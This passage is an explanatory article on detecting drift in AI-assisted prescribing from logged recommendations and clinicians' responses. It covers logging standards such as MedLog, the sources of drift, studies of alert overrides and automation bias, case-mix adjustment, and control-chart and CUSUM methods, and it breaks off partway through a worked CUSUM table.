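# Detecting drift in AI-assisted prescribing from logged recommendations and responses

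## AI-assisted prescribing, its logs and what can drift

AI-assisted prescribing is the use of software to recommend a drug, a dose or a renewal for a particular patient. Usually a clinician decides whether to follow the recommendation. In some newer systems, the software issues the prescription itself, and a clinician later checks every prescription or only a sample. Many of these systems keep a log of what the software recommended and sometimes of what happened next. Hospitals, insurers and regulators use these logs to find out whether prescribing is changing and whether patients are better or worse off as a result.

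A recommendation here is what the software advised for one patient at one moment, including advice to renew, change or stop a drug or to refer the patient. A response is what the clinician did with the recommendation, which could be to accept, modify, override or ignore it. Drift is a sustained change in the recommendations, in the responses, or in how well either fits what patients need. It can be an improvement or a decline.

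### Kinds of tool

Rule-based medication alerts are the oldest of these tools and involve no machine learning. When someone enters a drug, the software compares it with tables of known hazards and shows a warning if it finds a match. Utah Medicaid, the state's public health insurance for people on low incomes, reported for federal fiscal year 2022 that its pharmacy alerts relied on tables from the data supplier Medi-Span, with ratings for hazards such as drug interactions, doses too high for the patient's age and risks in pregnancy. Another rule caught early refills. Pharmacists could override an alert by entering a standard code. Such a rule gives the same output for the same input until somebody edits the rule or its table.

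Dose recommenders calculate how much of a drug to give. Warfarin, a blood thinner, and vancomycin, an antibiotic, are typical candidates because the gap between too little and too much is narrow and blood tests show how the patient is doing. Some programs apply a fixed formula to age, weight and kidney function. Others estimate how fast the patient clears the drug, or use machine learning on records of past patients. The output is a number, so a reviewer can measure how much the clinician's dose differed from it.

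Other systems use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to review a plan the clinician has already written. The model processes the draft together with the patient's notes and comments on it. A comment might point out a recorded penicillin allergy, or a dose that looks high for a child. Because the comments are free text, they are harder to analyse. Someone reviewing the logs has to decide what the model recommended before checking whether the clinician followed it.

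Renewal systems check a patient's request to continue a drug against records and rules, then approve it or pass it to a clinician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented a pilot with the company Doctronic as the country's first state-approved programme of this kind. A later Utah pilot allows August AI to compare refill requests with data from Surescripts, a network that carries pharmacies' dispensing records, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Some software also issues new prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health began doing so in Utah in October, for eight acne creams and gels.

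What the log can record depends heavily on whether the AI advises on prescriptions or issues them. In August AI's pilot, licensed prescribers at first review each refill before it reaches the patient, but in later phases they review refills only afterwards. The log then has no clinician response from the moment of decision, so the acceptance rate (the share of recommendations that clinicians follow) is no longer useful, and reviewers have to examine the cases themselves.

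### One prescription from data to outcome

A 70-year-old man with type 2 diabetes takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The kidneys clear metformin, so the drug can build up in his blood if they weaken. A routine test shows that his kidney function has fallen, and the laboratory enters the result in his electronic health record with a date and time.

The software can use that result only if it is in the data the software receives. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a full health record with a dispensing record of the kind Surescripts supplies. The dispensing record shows which drugs the patient collected. The health record may add laboratory values, blood pressure, new diagnoses, allergic reactions and hospital discharge notes. A hospital may have stopped a drug last week while the dispensing data still show an active prescription. For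 a man who collects his metformin on time, dispensing data alone would show no sign of a problem.

Suppose the software has the test result and recommends halving the dose. The clinician can accept the recommendation, modify it (by stopping the drug altogether, say), override it or ignore it. Unless the software's developers built a log, the recommendation may disappear when the clinician closes the window. An override is a decision to proceed against a recommendation, and it often leaves a trace because the software prompts the clinician for a reason. Ignoring a recommendation often leaves no trace, so the reviewer has to infer it from an order that never changed.

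Accepting a recommendation can also be a mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgement or other evidence should prevail. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a speech-analysis program wrongly flags patients as cognitively impaired because its training data included few accents like theirs. Some clinicians accept the result even though standard memory tests suggest otherwise. In a log, these acceptances would look the same as justified ones.

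The last steps leave better records, but in other places. The prescribing system records the drug, the dose and the prescriber's name. The pharmacy records what it dispensed and usually sends a claim to an insurer. Nobody records whether the man takes the tablets. His outcome may show up in a blood test three months later, or in an admission to a hospital that shares no data with the first one.

Ordering and dispensing leave the most reliable records, but those records don't show what the software contributed. An order for 500 mg twice a day could come from a clinician who followed the software's advice or from one who had already decided to cut the dose. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer needs the recommendation, the time it appeared and the state of the order before then.

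### What a MedLog record holds

Electronic health records keep audit logs of who opened and edited what, but these logs do not record the use of AI models, and medicine has no widely adopted standard for recording it. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a standard called MedLog, modeled on syslog, the protocol that computer networks use to record events. Each call to an AI model creates one record with nine fields.

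MedLog is still a proposal, and none of its four reported deployments involved a prescribing tool. They covered warnings of organ failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, worsening tetanus in Ho Chi Minh City, quality reporting on sepsis care in San Diego and missed appointments in New York. MedLog's fields can still be used for prescribing without much difficulty, as the metformin case shows.

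| Field | What it would hold for the metformin recommendation | What a reviewer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Header | An event identifier, the time of the call and the time the software fetched its data | The order of events, such as whether the kidney result arrived before or after the advice |
| Model | The name and version of the model, with links to its documentation | Any way to match a change in advice to a software update |
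| User | The program that made the call and, where possible, the clinician behind it | Whether a shift involves the whole clinic or three prescribers |
| Target | The patient's identifier | The link to orders, dispensing and later admissions |
| Inputs | Age, current dose and kidney result, or pointers to them | Whether bad advice came from bad data, and whether the patients have changed |
| Artifacts | Material from in between, such as retrieved guideline text or uncertainty estimates | The step at which things went wrong, for instance the retrieval of an outdated guideline |
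| Outputs | "Reduce to 500 mg twice a day", with any explanation on the screen | The recommendation itself |
| Outcomes | The new order, the next blood test, an admission | Whether anyone acted on the advice and how the patient fared |
| Feedback | The clinician's rating, comment or reason for overriding | Why the clinician disagreed |

The software writes each record in stages. When it calls the model, a first message stores the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages add the rest under the same identifier. A record therefore exists even if the model crashes, and a hospital can add an outcome months later. If the inputs are large, the record may hold only a pointer to the database, which works as long as the database keeps the values the model used.

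The format has no separate field for the clinician's response. Noori and colleagues place clinical actions, such as whether a patient received a suggested therapy, under outcomes, but in Ho Chi Minh City they stored under feedback whether a clinician had handled or ignored an alert. Two hospitals could both comply with the format and record overrides in different fields, so anyone comparing their override rates would first have to find where each hospital records them.

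The proposal allows clinics with few resources to log as few as three fields: header, model and outputs. With these, a clinic can count recommendations each week and compare the counts with the timing of software updates. If advice to reduce metformin doubles on the day a new version goes live, the clinic will be able to see the change. The three fields don't show whether patients had become sicker, whether clinicians followed the advice, or whether it was right.

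Incomplete records also make drift harder to detect. A hospital may save storage by keeping full records only for high-risk cases. Noori and colleagues warn that such a collection over-represents cases that somebody already thought unusual and contains few routine ones, where a slow failure or growing automation bias would show up. When a doctor consults a consumer chatbot on a private phone, the hospital has no record of it. If a hospital narrows its definition of a recordable adverse event, the count falls even though care has not changed.

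### Four sources of change

When a rate calculated from the log changes, the cause may be a change in the patients, the recommender, the clinicians or the accepted standard of care.

The first source of drift is a change in the patients. For example, a renewal service that mostly handled blood-pressure tablets for people in their fifties might sign up a group of nursing homes. Kidney disease is more common among the new patients, so the same software would more often advise lowering a dose or seeing a doctor. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that where treatment depends on a risk threshold, a change in the patients can alter how many of them are treated even when the model stays the same.

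Changes in case mix, the make-up of patients and requests, can also distort the figures on clinicians. Suppose clinicians accept 90% of recommendations to renew a drug and 50% of recommendations to change a dose. If renewals make up 80% of the log, the overall acceptance rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If renewals fall to 60% of the log, the overall rate drops eight points to 74%, even though clinicians accept each type of recommendation as often as before.

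A recommender includes the rules and the data feed as well as the model, and a fault in the feed is easy to mistake for a change in the patients. If a laboratory adopts a new kidney test that reads slightly high, everybody's kidneys look a little worse, and a dose recommender starts to advise more reductions. Noori and colleagues report a similar case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli provider, with a model that predicts hospital admissions. Monitoring picked up a shift in one blood value in mid-2023, a few months after a central switch to a new test kit. Developers also change recommenders on purpose, by retraining a model, editing a table or moving the threshold at which an alert fires.

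Clinicians' responses can change even if the patients and software do not. In the first month of a new drug interaction alert, doctors may read it and often change the order. A year later, they may close it within a second, or they may have learned which versions of the alert deserve attention and so override the trivial ones faster and the serious ones less often.

A change in the standard of care is the hardest of the four to spot, because the log need not change. If a guideline body lowers the target for systolic blood pressure from 140 to 130, a tool built on the old target will still recommend no change in treatment for a patient at 135, and a chart of its recommendations will stay flat. Concordance, the agreement between the software's recommendation and a reviewer's judgement of the same case, will fall, but only someone who reviews cases against the new guideline will notice.

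Statisticians divide the ground differently. Rotalinti and colleagues, who report the consensus of an expert group at the UK medicines regulator, compare two batches of data, with X for a model's inputs and y for the outcome it predicts:

- covariate drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs;
- target drift is a change in P(y), the distribution of the outcome;
- concept drift is a change in P(y|X), the relation between the two.

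These three definitions suit a prediction model and specify which quantity to test, but they work less well for a prescribing log because they group dissimilar changes together. An older patient population and a miscalibrated kidney test both count as covariate drift, although the response to one is to add doctors' appointments and the response to the other is to contact the laboratory. A new guideline and a deliberate change of alert threshold both count as concept drift. The definitions also leave out what clinicians do with a recommendation.

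Several sources of drift may also occur together. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of sepsis prediction, where early treatment prompted by the software changes the patients' physiology, the tests that clinicians order and the relationship between the model's inputs and the outcome. They consider it an open problem to determine how much each cause contributes to a fall in performance. A dose recommender could create the same difficulty, since the doses it suggests this month affect the blood results it receives next month.

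A rise or fall in a logged measure does not show whether the change is good. Suppose an update lets the recommender read kidney results from outside laboratories. Advice to reduce metformin doubles overnight, and overrides rise as clinicians see unfamiliar warnings. This pattern is worth investigating because a malfunction could also produce it, but if the extra warnings are correct, patients who were taking too much metformin now have a chance of a safer dose.

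### Drift, single errors and protocol violations

An error is one decision that was wrong for one patient. For example, a nurse enters a child's weight in pounds where the form expects kilograms, and the software recommends more than twice the right dose. Such errors are serious, but if they affect one recommendation in a thousand this year and affected one in a thousand last year, the error rate is steady and there is no drift to detect. It becomes drift if the rate rises to three in a thousand and stays there.

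A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. In the San Diego deployment, pairs of repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. One odd recommendation may therefore be ordinary variation, and a reviewer needs many cases, or repeated runs of one case, before concluding that the model's behaviour has changed.

A protocol violation is a recommendation or action that breaks a written rule without a permitted reason. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the company's software to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and bars it from starting drugs, handling controlled substances or changing treatment plans. Changing a dose would therefore be a violation even if the new dose suited the patient better. A renewal can also follow every rule and still harm a patient whose kidney trouble the system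 had no record of.

Practice can also drift a long way without any errors or violations. If a system issued mostly 30-day renewals in spring and mostly 90-day renewals by autumn, each one would be within the rules, but patients would be asked how they were far less often. Counting renewal lengths by month would reveal this change, which a search for broken rules would miss.

Prescribing rules change, so reviewers need to check each renewal against the rules in force on its date. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list that Doctronic's software may renew. Once such a change takes effect, a previously permitted renewal becomes a violation, and a sudden drop to zero in flecainide renewals is the expected result. Logs also need to record the reasons for permitted exceptions. Utah Medicaid's pharmacists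 could authorise an early refill for a patient who had lost the medicine or was going on holiday, and without the reason in the log, those refills would look like breaches.

### Drug utilization review in Medicaid

Reviewing prescriptions after the fact is much older than medical AI. The Social Security Act requires Medicaid, which the US federal government and the states run jointly, to carry out drug utilization review (DUR). Prospective review consists of the alerts that pharmacists receive before they dispense, and retrospective review uses insurance claims. Utah Code's *Retrospective and prospective DUR* (2026) directs the state's programme to analyse claims for patterns of fraud, abuse, gross overuse and inappropriate or medically unnecessary care.

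In Utah, the Medicaid pharmacy team develops the criteria and applies them jointly with a review board. Pharmacists then call or write to prescribers. One programme concerned opioid doses, measured in morphine equivalents. In 2019 the daily limit was 90 mg for patients new to opioids and 180 mg for those already taking them. The state lowered the limit to 90 mg for everyone during fiscal year 2020. In the part of Medicaid that pays pharmacies directly, the number of members at or above 90 mg fell from 64 in October 2019 to 42 in October 2022. Over roughly the same three years, the number of children under six on antipsychotics fell from 16 to 1. The share of children on antipsychotics who had metabolic screening rose from 22% in 2019 to 27% in 2021, then fell back to 22% by September 2022.

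The falls in high-dose opioids and in antipsychotics for young children were deliberate and lasted, but the gain in screening did not. All these figures are before-and-after counts with no comparison group. In the opioid programme, the state tightened the limit while its pharmacists were contacting prescribers, so it is impossible to tell which caused the fall. The claims do not show whether the patients who came off high doses had their pain under control.

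Claims also omit most of what a reviewer of AI-assisted prescribing would want, including the recommendation itself. Alert overrides were a partial exception, since pharmacists entered a code for each one. But Utah Medicaid said its contractor provided reports on individual pharmacies' overrides only as needed, not periodically.

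## What logs show about clinicians' responses over time

A hospital that logs each recommendation and the response to it can track the acceptance rate from month to month, which isn't possible with Medicaid claims. Most studies of such logs are descriptive. They count responses over a period and compare groups of doctors or types of alert, but have no control group working without the software. According to *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), research on overrides goes back two decades and deals mostly with acute, one-off decisions. Renewals and long-term treatment, where the same advice recurs for the same patient, have received much less attention.

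### MedGuard in Taichung

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, followed a machine-learning tool called MedGuard through 2023 in the outpatient clinics of a teaching hospital in Taichung, Taiwan. MedGuard compares each drug with the diagnoses on the prescription sheet. Its developers used 1.3 billion prescriptions from the national insurance database to work out which drugs and diagnoses usually go together. If a drug matches no diagnosis on the sheet, the software flags it and suggests diagnoses that would explain it. The physician can import one of these, enter a different one, or click "Cancel" or "Decline". Accepting a suggestion may therefore only add a missing diagnosis, such as high blood pressure for a patient on amlodipine, and leave the drug unchanged.

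Over the year, 44 physicians wrote 438,558 prescriptions and MedGuard flagged 10,006 of them (2.28%). Physicians accepted at least one recommendation on 56.55% of the flagged prescriptions. This rate fell from 72% to 51% and levelled off from September. The acceptance rate for individual recommendations averaged 46.42% and fell from 63% to 42%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that as physicians got used to the tool, they left fewer obvious gaps, so later alerts concerned harder cases and physicians were less inclined to accept them. That is plausible, but the group of physicians was also changing. Fourteen departments started in January and others joined between March and September, while the number of physicians using the tool grew from 17 to 44. Acceptance ranged from 96.59% in ophthalmology to 0% in rheumatology and surgery. Surgery, which joined in March, would have lowered the overall rate,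 while paediatrics (81.90%), which joined in August, would have raised it.

The monthly comparison adjusted for patients' age and sex but not for department, and the rate levelled off in the month the last department joined. A better test of learning would follow only the physicians who joined early and check whether MedGuard flagged a smaller share of their prescriptions as the year went on. The study had no control group and did not measure patient outcomes. The authors' affiliations include AESOP Technology, which develops MedGuard.

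Comparisons with earlier versions of the tool are risky because the meaning of "accepted" has changed. Liu and colleagues cite a two-year study of an earlier version in which physicians accepted 48.88% of alerts, but that study counted an alert as accepted even if the physician only acknowledged it. Only 28.08% of the accepted alerts, or about 14% of all alerts, led to a changed prescription.

### Overrides of rule-based alerts

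Older evidence comes from rule-based alerts. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) analysed 2,706,395 alerts to 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital between July 2016 and December 2017. These minimally interruptive alerts appeared under the order line as the doctor typed, with no pop-up requiring a response. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them.

Cha and colleagues looked for a change over time using piecewise regression, which fits a line with a bend and estimates from the data where the bend falls. They found the bend at month 12, after which overrides rose. On average, a doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

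Newcomers cannot explain this rise, because the study included only doctors who had written orders in every month. Doctors who received more alerts showed larger increases, and trainees' rates rose more than professors' did. These findings are consistent with doctors tiring of the alerts. But alerts also became more frequent after the first year, and the supplier updated its rule tables every month. The log did not record why doctors overrode alerts, so an update that added trivial warnings would have produced much the same pattern.

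In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) also checked whether overrides were justified. At two hospitals in Riyadh, doctors overrode 95.2% of 4,446,730 alerts between June 2015 and December 2017. Almost 80% of the alerts warned of duplicate drugs, and a doctor could set off several of these just by combining warfarin tablets of different strengths into a 9 mg dose.

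Two pharmacists read the patients' records for 307 overrides and judged 79.5% of them appropriate. For alerts about a new drug allergy, only 43.2% (16 of 37) were judged appropriate. The sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, so duplicates made up 12% of it but 80% of the full log. Weighting each type by its actual number of overrides raises the share judged appropriate to about 87%, and the allergy alerts have almost no effect on that figure. Override rates also changed little from year to year, so a hospital that watched only the overall rate would have missed the doubtful allergy overrides.

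*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a 2018 review, cites a study of two US medical centres in which the share of drug allergy alerts that clinicians overrode rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

Acceptance doesn't always fall. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Yearly acceptance was 60%, 64%, 66%, 62% and 60%, and chance could explain the variation. But doctors in family and internal medicine accepted 48% of the alerts, while those treating inpatients accepted 86%. Doctors accepted 40% when the patient already had a painkiller of this kind on record, and 96% when the patient didn't, as calculated from the published counts. A clinic's acceptance rate could therefore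 fall as more of its patients come to have such a painkiller on record, even if its doctors treat each kind of patient as before.

### Inferring a response from later orders

Many systems have no "accept" button. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* (Bittmann, Scherkl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes in-dialog analysis, which counts clicks on "accept" or "override", from event analysis, which searches the medication record for a later change that fits the advice. Heidelberg University Hospital can only use event analysis because its doctors open a separate window to see the alerts, and the system does not record whether they looked or what they decided.

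Bittmann and colleagues divided each hospital stay into 24-hour intervals and wrote a program that compares the alerts displayed in one interval with those in the next. An alert that disappears while the prescription continues, for instance because a doctor has lowered an excessive dose, counts as "absent", which the team takes as a sign of acceptance. An alert that stays until transfer, discharge or the end of the prescription counts as "persistent". The team excluded one-time prescriptions and alerts that first appeared on the day of discharge, since there was no following day to compare. That left 11,428 alerts from 1,670 cases over three and a half months. Overall, 56.1% of alerts became absent, including 80.9% of those for drug interactions and 48.1% of those for duplicates.

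The method probably overestimates acceptance. A doctor may switch a drug because the patient tolerates it badly, without opening the alert window. Bittmann and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not estimate how many alerts would have disappeared anyway. A duplicate alert that persists can be harmless, since many of these alerts concerned drugs that doctors had prescribed as alternatives to one another, for use as needed.

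The length of the interval changes the result. When a patient moves to another ward in Heidelberg, the system pauses the prescriptions until a doctor on the new ward reactivates them, and the alerts disappear for a few hours. An hourly comparison would count every pause as an acceptance and every return as a new alert. The 24-hour interval avoids most of these errors.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 382 alerts from the emergency department of the Seoul hospital that Cha and colleagues had studied, and found that doctors often re-entered orders they had deleted. The log alone showed 200 overrides and 182 apparent acceptances. The reviewers then also counted an alert as overridden if a doctor ordered the same prescription for the same patient again within 48 hours. This raised the number of overrides to 355, so at least 155 of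 the 182 apparent acceptances were really overrides.

The new override rate of 92.9% is far above the 61.9% from the earlier study, but calling the difference drift would be wrong, because Park and colleagues deliberately picked alerts that doctors often overrode and the hospital had switched to another supplier of rules. Most of the overrides also seem to have been sensible, since only 7.3% of the alerts suited the patient's condition.

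Suppose a doctor deletes an antibiotic order after a dose alert and enters it again 30 hours later. This counts as an acceptance with a 24-hour window but as an override with a 48-hour window. Longer windows catch more of these reversals, but when the method looks for changed orders, they also pick up more changes unrelated to the alert. A team has to use the same window for every month, or the rate will jump when the window changes.

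### Responses to language-model advice

One comment from a language model can contain several suggestions, and a clinician may follow only some of them. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 clinics in Kenya where clinicians could click a button for advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Physicians compared the clinician's notes before and after the advice in 1,469 encounters from July to September 2024. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The clinician made changes in the other 552, including changes to the treatment plan in 436.

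The reviewers considered the advice potentially harmful in 115 encounters, and in 67 of these (58%) the final notes reflected it fully or in part. By the team's count, clinicians followed only 22% of the beneficial advice. The evidence that clinicians favored bad advice is weaker than these two percentages suggest. When the team audited the cases with major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A comparison of notes can count such a case as adopted advice even though the clinician made the mistake before seeing the advice.

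Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the study was also too short to reveal drift. Use of the tool grew quickly over the three months. In July no clinic used it in more than 54% of consultations, but by September seven of the 16 used it in more than 60%. The September cases may therefore differ from the July ones.

Another method is to run the model again on the revised plan and see whether its warning has cleared, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) did in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Partial responses are a problem for any method. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial published in 2026, clinicians fully followed 19.5% of 1,000 serious warnings and partly followed another 57.3%. The acceptance rate is therefore 76.8% if partial responses count and 19.5% if they don't.

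### How case mix moves the rate

A shift in case mix can lower acceptance by much more than the eight points in the earlier example of renewals and dose changes. Suppose doctors accept 80% of interaction alerts and 20% of duplicate-drug alerts. In spring, 70% of alerts are for interactions and 30% are for duplicates, so overall acceptance is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%. By autumn the proportions have reversed, and acceptance is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%, a drop of 24 points although no doctor has changed behaviour. A hospital's alerts could shift this way if it had more patients on warfarin with mixed tablet strengths, as in Riyadh.

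Standardising the rate corrects for this by applying the spring proportions to the autumn acceptance rates. In this example the result is 62% again, so the doctors' behaviour has not changed. If acceptance of interaction alerts had also slipped from 80% to 70%, the raw autumn rate would be 35%, and the standardised rate would be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55%. The seven-point fall from 62% to 55% would reflect a change in the doctors' behaviour.

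Case mix can also hide a real change from anyone who tracks only the overall acceptance rate. If the proportions moved the other way, from 30/70 to 70/30, while acceptance of interaction alerts fell from 80% to 46%, the overall rate would stay at 38%.

Standardising can adjust only for differences that the log records. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, based on 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, found that doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. A month with many minor cases would therefore raise the override rate, and a team without severity scores could easily mistake this for a change in doctors' behaviour.

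### Why acceptance might fall

If a fall exceeds a control chart's limits for chance variation and remains after standardising, the usual suspected cause is alert fatigue, in which doctors respond less and less to a type of alert as they see it repeatedly. Analysts can look for it using response time, measured from when the alert appears to when the doctor clicks.

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, examined 66,049 alerts to 1,152 physicians in Singapore. The alert concerned urinary catheters, so this is only indirect evidence about prescribing. The hospital had just introduced the alert, so the team could follow physicians from their first encounter with it. Physicians dismissed 91.2% of the alerts, and they dismissed 72.5% of all alerts within three seconds. The average response time fell from 5.90 seconds at the first exposure to 2.43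 seconds at the sixtieth.

Wang and colleagues also calculated a habit strength, H, for each physician. It starts at zero and changes after every alert:

H(next) = H + α × (a − H)

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, H is 0.1 after one dismissal, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten in a row. A one-standard-deviation rise in H was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert. The model compared each physician with their own behavior at other times, so a general dislike of alerts does not explain the result.

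At least some of these dismissals may have been correct. The alert came back every time a physician opened the record, until somebody acted on it, so a physician who had already decided that the patient needed the catheter might dismiss it ten times, quickly and correctly. A one-second response suggests that the physician did not read the text on that occasion, but it doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

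Acceptance can also fall because the advice has become worse, even if the tool hasn't changed. In Taichung, rheumatologists prescribed omeprazole to protect the stomachs of patients on steroids, and MedGuard suggested diagnoses of reflux or ulcers. If more departments began to use omeprazole preventively, these suggestions would be correct less often. Overrides would then be concentrated on omeprazole, whereas fatigue should increase overrides of useful and useless alerts alike.

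More encouragingly, acceptance may fall because doctors write better prescriptions to begin with. Suppose a tool flags 300 of 10,000 prescriptions. Doctors accept 90% of its 200 warnings about obvious mistakes and 30% of its 100 warnings about borderline cases, so they accept 210 out of 300 overall, or 70%. A year later, the doctors have learned to avoid all but 50 of the obvious mistakes. If nothing else changes, they now accept 75 warnings out of 150, or 50%. The acceptance rate has fallen about as much as it did in Taichung, but the tool also flags half as many prescriptions. Korom and colleagues saw a change of this kind in Kenya, where the share of visits that began with a serious warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool.

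### Why acceptance might rise

A rising acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose 80% of a tool's recommendations are right, and clinicians accept 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall acceptance is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. Over the next year, the overall rate rises to 85%.

Better advice or automation bias could explain a rise in acceptance from 80% to 85%. If 80% of recommendations are right at first, and clinicians accept 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, they accept 80% overall. Acceptance rises to 85% if 90% of recommendations are now right and clinicians are as careful as before (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40%). It also rises to 85% if the advice is no better but clinicians now accept 65% of the wrong recommendations (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 65%). Out of every 100 recommendations, the number of wrong ones that clinicians accept falls from eight to four in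 the first case and rises from eight to 13 in the second.

The acceptance rate alone is not enough to distinguish these two cases. Somebody has to judge whether at least a sample of the recommendations were right, then calculate acceptance separately for right and wrong ones. Researchers studying automation bias can plant wrong advice in experiments, but a hospital has to find enough naturally occurring mistakes in its log. Knowing what the clinician had planned before the advice appeared also helps, as in the metformin case.

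### Log fields that separate the explanations

| Explanation | What else should change | Fields a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | Responses get faster with exposure, and acceptance of useful alerts falls too | Response time, clinician, number of earlier exposures |
| Worse advice | Concordance falls, often for particular drugs or after an update | Software version, drug, inputs, reviewer's verdict |
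| Better first prescriptions | The tool flags a smaller share of prescriptions | Draft order before the advice, all prescriptions including those without alerts |
| Different case mix | Rates within each type of alert stay level | Alert type, department, severity of illness |
| Better advice | Concordance rises, and acceptance of wrong advice does not | Software version, reviewer's verdict |
| Automation bias | Acceptance of wrong advice rises | Reviewer's verdict, clinician's plan before the advice, response time |

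Override reasons are often uninformative, though they should be the most direct evidence. In Riyadh, the software required doctors to give a reason for every override. They chose "physician approved override" for 43.3% of overrides, which explains nothing, and another 37.7% were recorded as having no reason selected. Doctors typed free text in 13,461 cases, but 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

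A shorter list of clinical reasons would probably work better, especially if the software asked for a reason only after serious alerts. Choosing "patient already tolerates this combination" suggests that the alert ignores the patient's history, and a "preventive use" option would have revealed the omeprazole problem in Taichung. The reasons would still need checking against patients' records, since a doctor in a hurry can pick the first item on even a short list.

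## Statistical tests for change in a log

Even a standardised acceptance rate varies by chance. If clinicians accept 60% of recommendations in the long run, the rate may be 58% one month and 63% the next although nothing has changed. Statistical monitoring uses a rule, set in advance, for when a departure from the long-run rate is too large or has lasted too long to attribute to chance. Most of the methods come from factory quality control and need some adjustment for a prescribing log.

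### Choosing a measure, a unit of time and a baseline

The measure needs a numerator and a denominator whose definitions stay the same throughout the log. For an acceptance rate, these could be the number of recommendations that clinicians followed within 48 hours and the number they saw. A proportion is usually safer than a raw count, which rises when the clinic gets busier.

The choice of measure also determines which kinds of drift a test can detect. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a nine-year study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients correctly by risk, but their predicted probabilities moved away from the actual rates. A team that tracked only the ranking would have missed this change. If its software recommended treatment above a fixed probability, it could have recommended treatment for too many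 patients or too few.

Daily rates show a change earliest, but they vary widely because each is based on few cases. Yearly rates are steadier but show it late. The example in this section uses monthly rates as a compromise, with 400 recommendations in each month.

The baseline should come from a period when the team has reason to believe the system was working. Twelve months is a sensible minimum because it covers every season. The team should then freeze the baseline. If the team keeps adding recent months to it, a slow decline lowers the baseline along with the monthly rate, and no month looks unusual. In the example, the baseline acceptance rate is 60%.

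### A control chart for a proportion

A control chart plots the rate for each month between two limits that chance alone would rarely cross. The limits depend on the standard error, which measures how far a monthly rate typically strays from the long-run rate by chance:

SE = √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

upper limit = p₀ + 3 × SE

lower limit = p₀ − 3 × SE

Here p₀ is the baseline rate and n is the number of recommendations in the month. With p₀ = 0.60 and n = 400, the standard error is √(0.24 / 400) = 0.0245, or 2.45 percentage points, and the limits are about 52.7% and 67.3%. They are called "three-sigma limits" because statisticians write the standard error as σ (sigma). The limits widen as n falls, so a holiday month with 100 recommendations has a standard error of 4.9 points and limits of 45.3% and 74.7%.

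A month outside the limits is a signal to investigate. If acceptance has stayed at 60%, about 0.27% of months will fall outside by chance. The chart detects sudden, large changes well, such as a drop to 45% after a botched update, but detects small ones poorly. If acceptance falls to 57.5% and stays there, most months will land between 55% and 60%, well inside the limits.

### A CUSUM for small, lasting changes

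A control chart judges each month separately, so ten slightly low months in a row count for no more than one. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the small shortfalls together. The calculation first expresses each month's departure in standard errors, then updates a running total:

y = (p − p₀) / SE

C(new) = max(0, C(old) − y − k)

Here p is the month's acceptance rate, y is its distance from the baseline in standard errors, and C is the running total, which starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance k each month keeps ordinary variation from building up. Analysts usually set k to half the shift they want to detect quickly, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error. The "max" keeps the total from going below zero, so a run of months with high acceptance cannot cancel out a later decline. The chart signals when C exceeds a threshold h, here 5. A second total, with + y in place of −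 y, detects rises.

The table follows nine invented months after acceptance has fallen to about 57.5%.

| Month | Accepted out of 400 | Rate | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 236 | 59.0% | −0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 226 | 56.5% | −1.43 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 232 | 58.0% | −0.82 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 220 | 55.0% | −2.04 | 2.79 |
| 5 | 238 | 59.5% | −0.20 | 2.49 |
| 6 | 228 | 57.0% | −1.22 | 3.21 |
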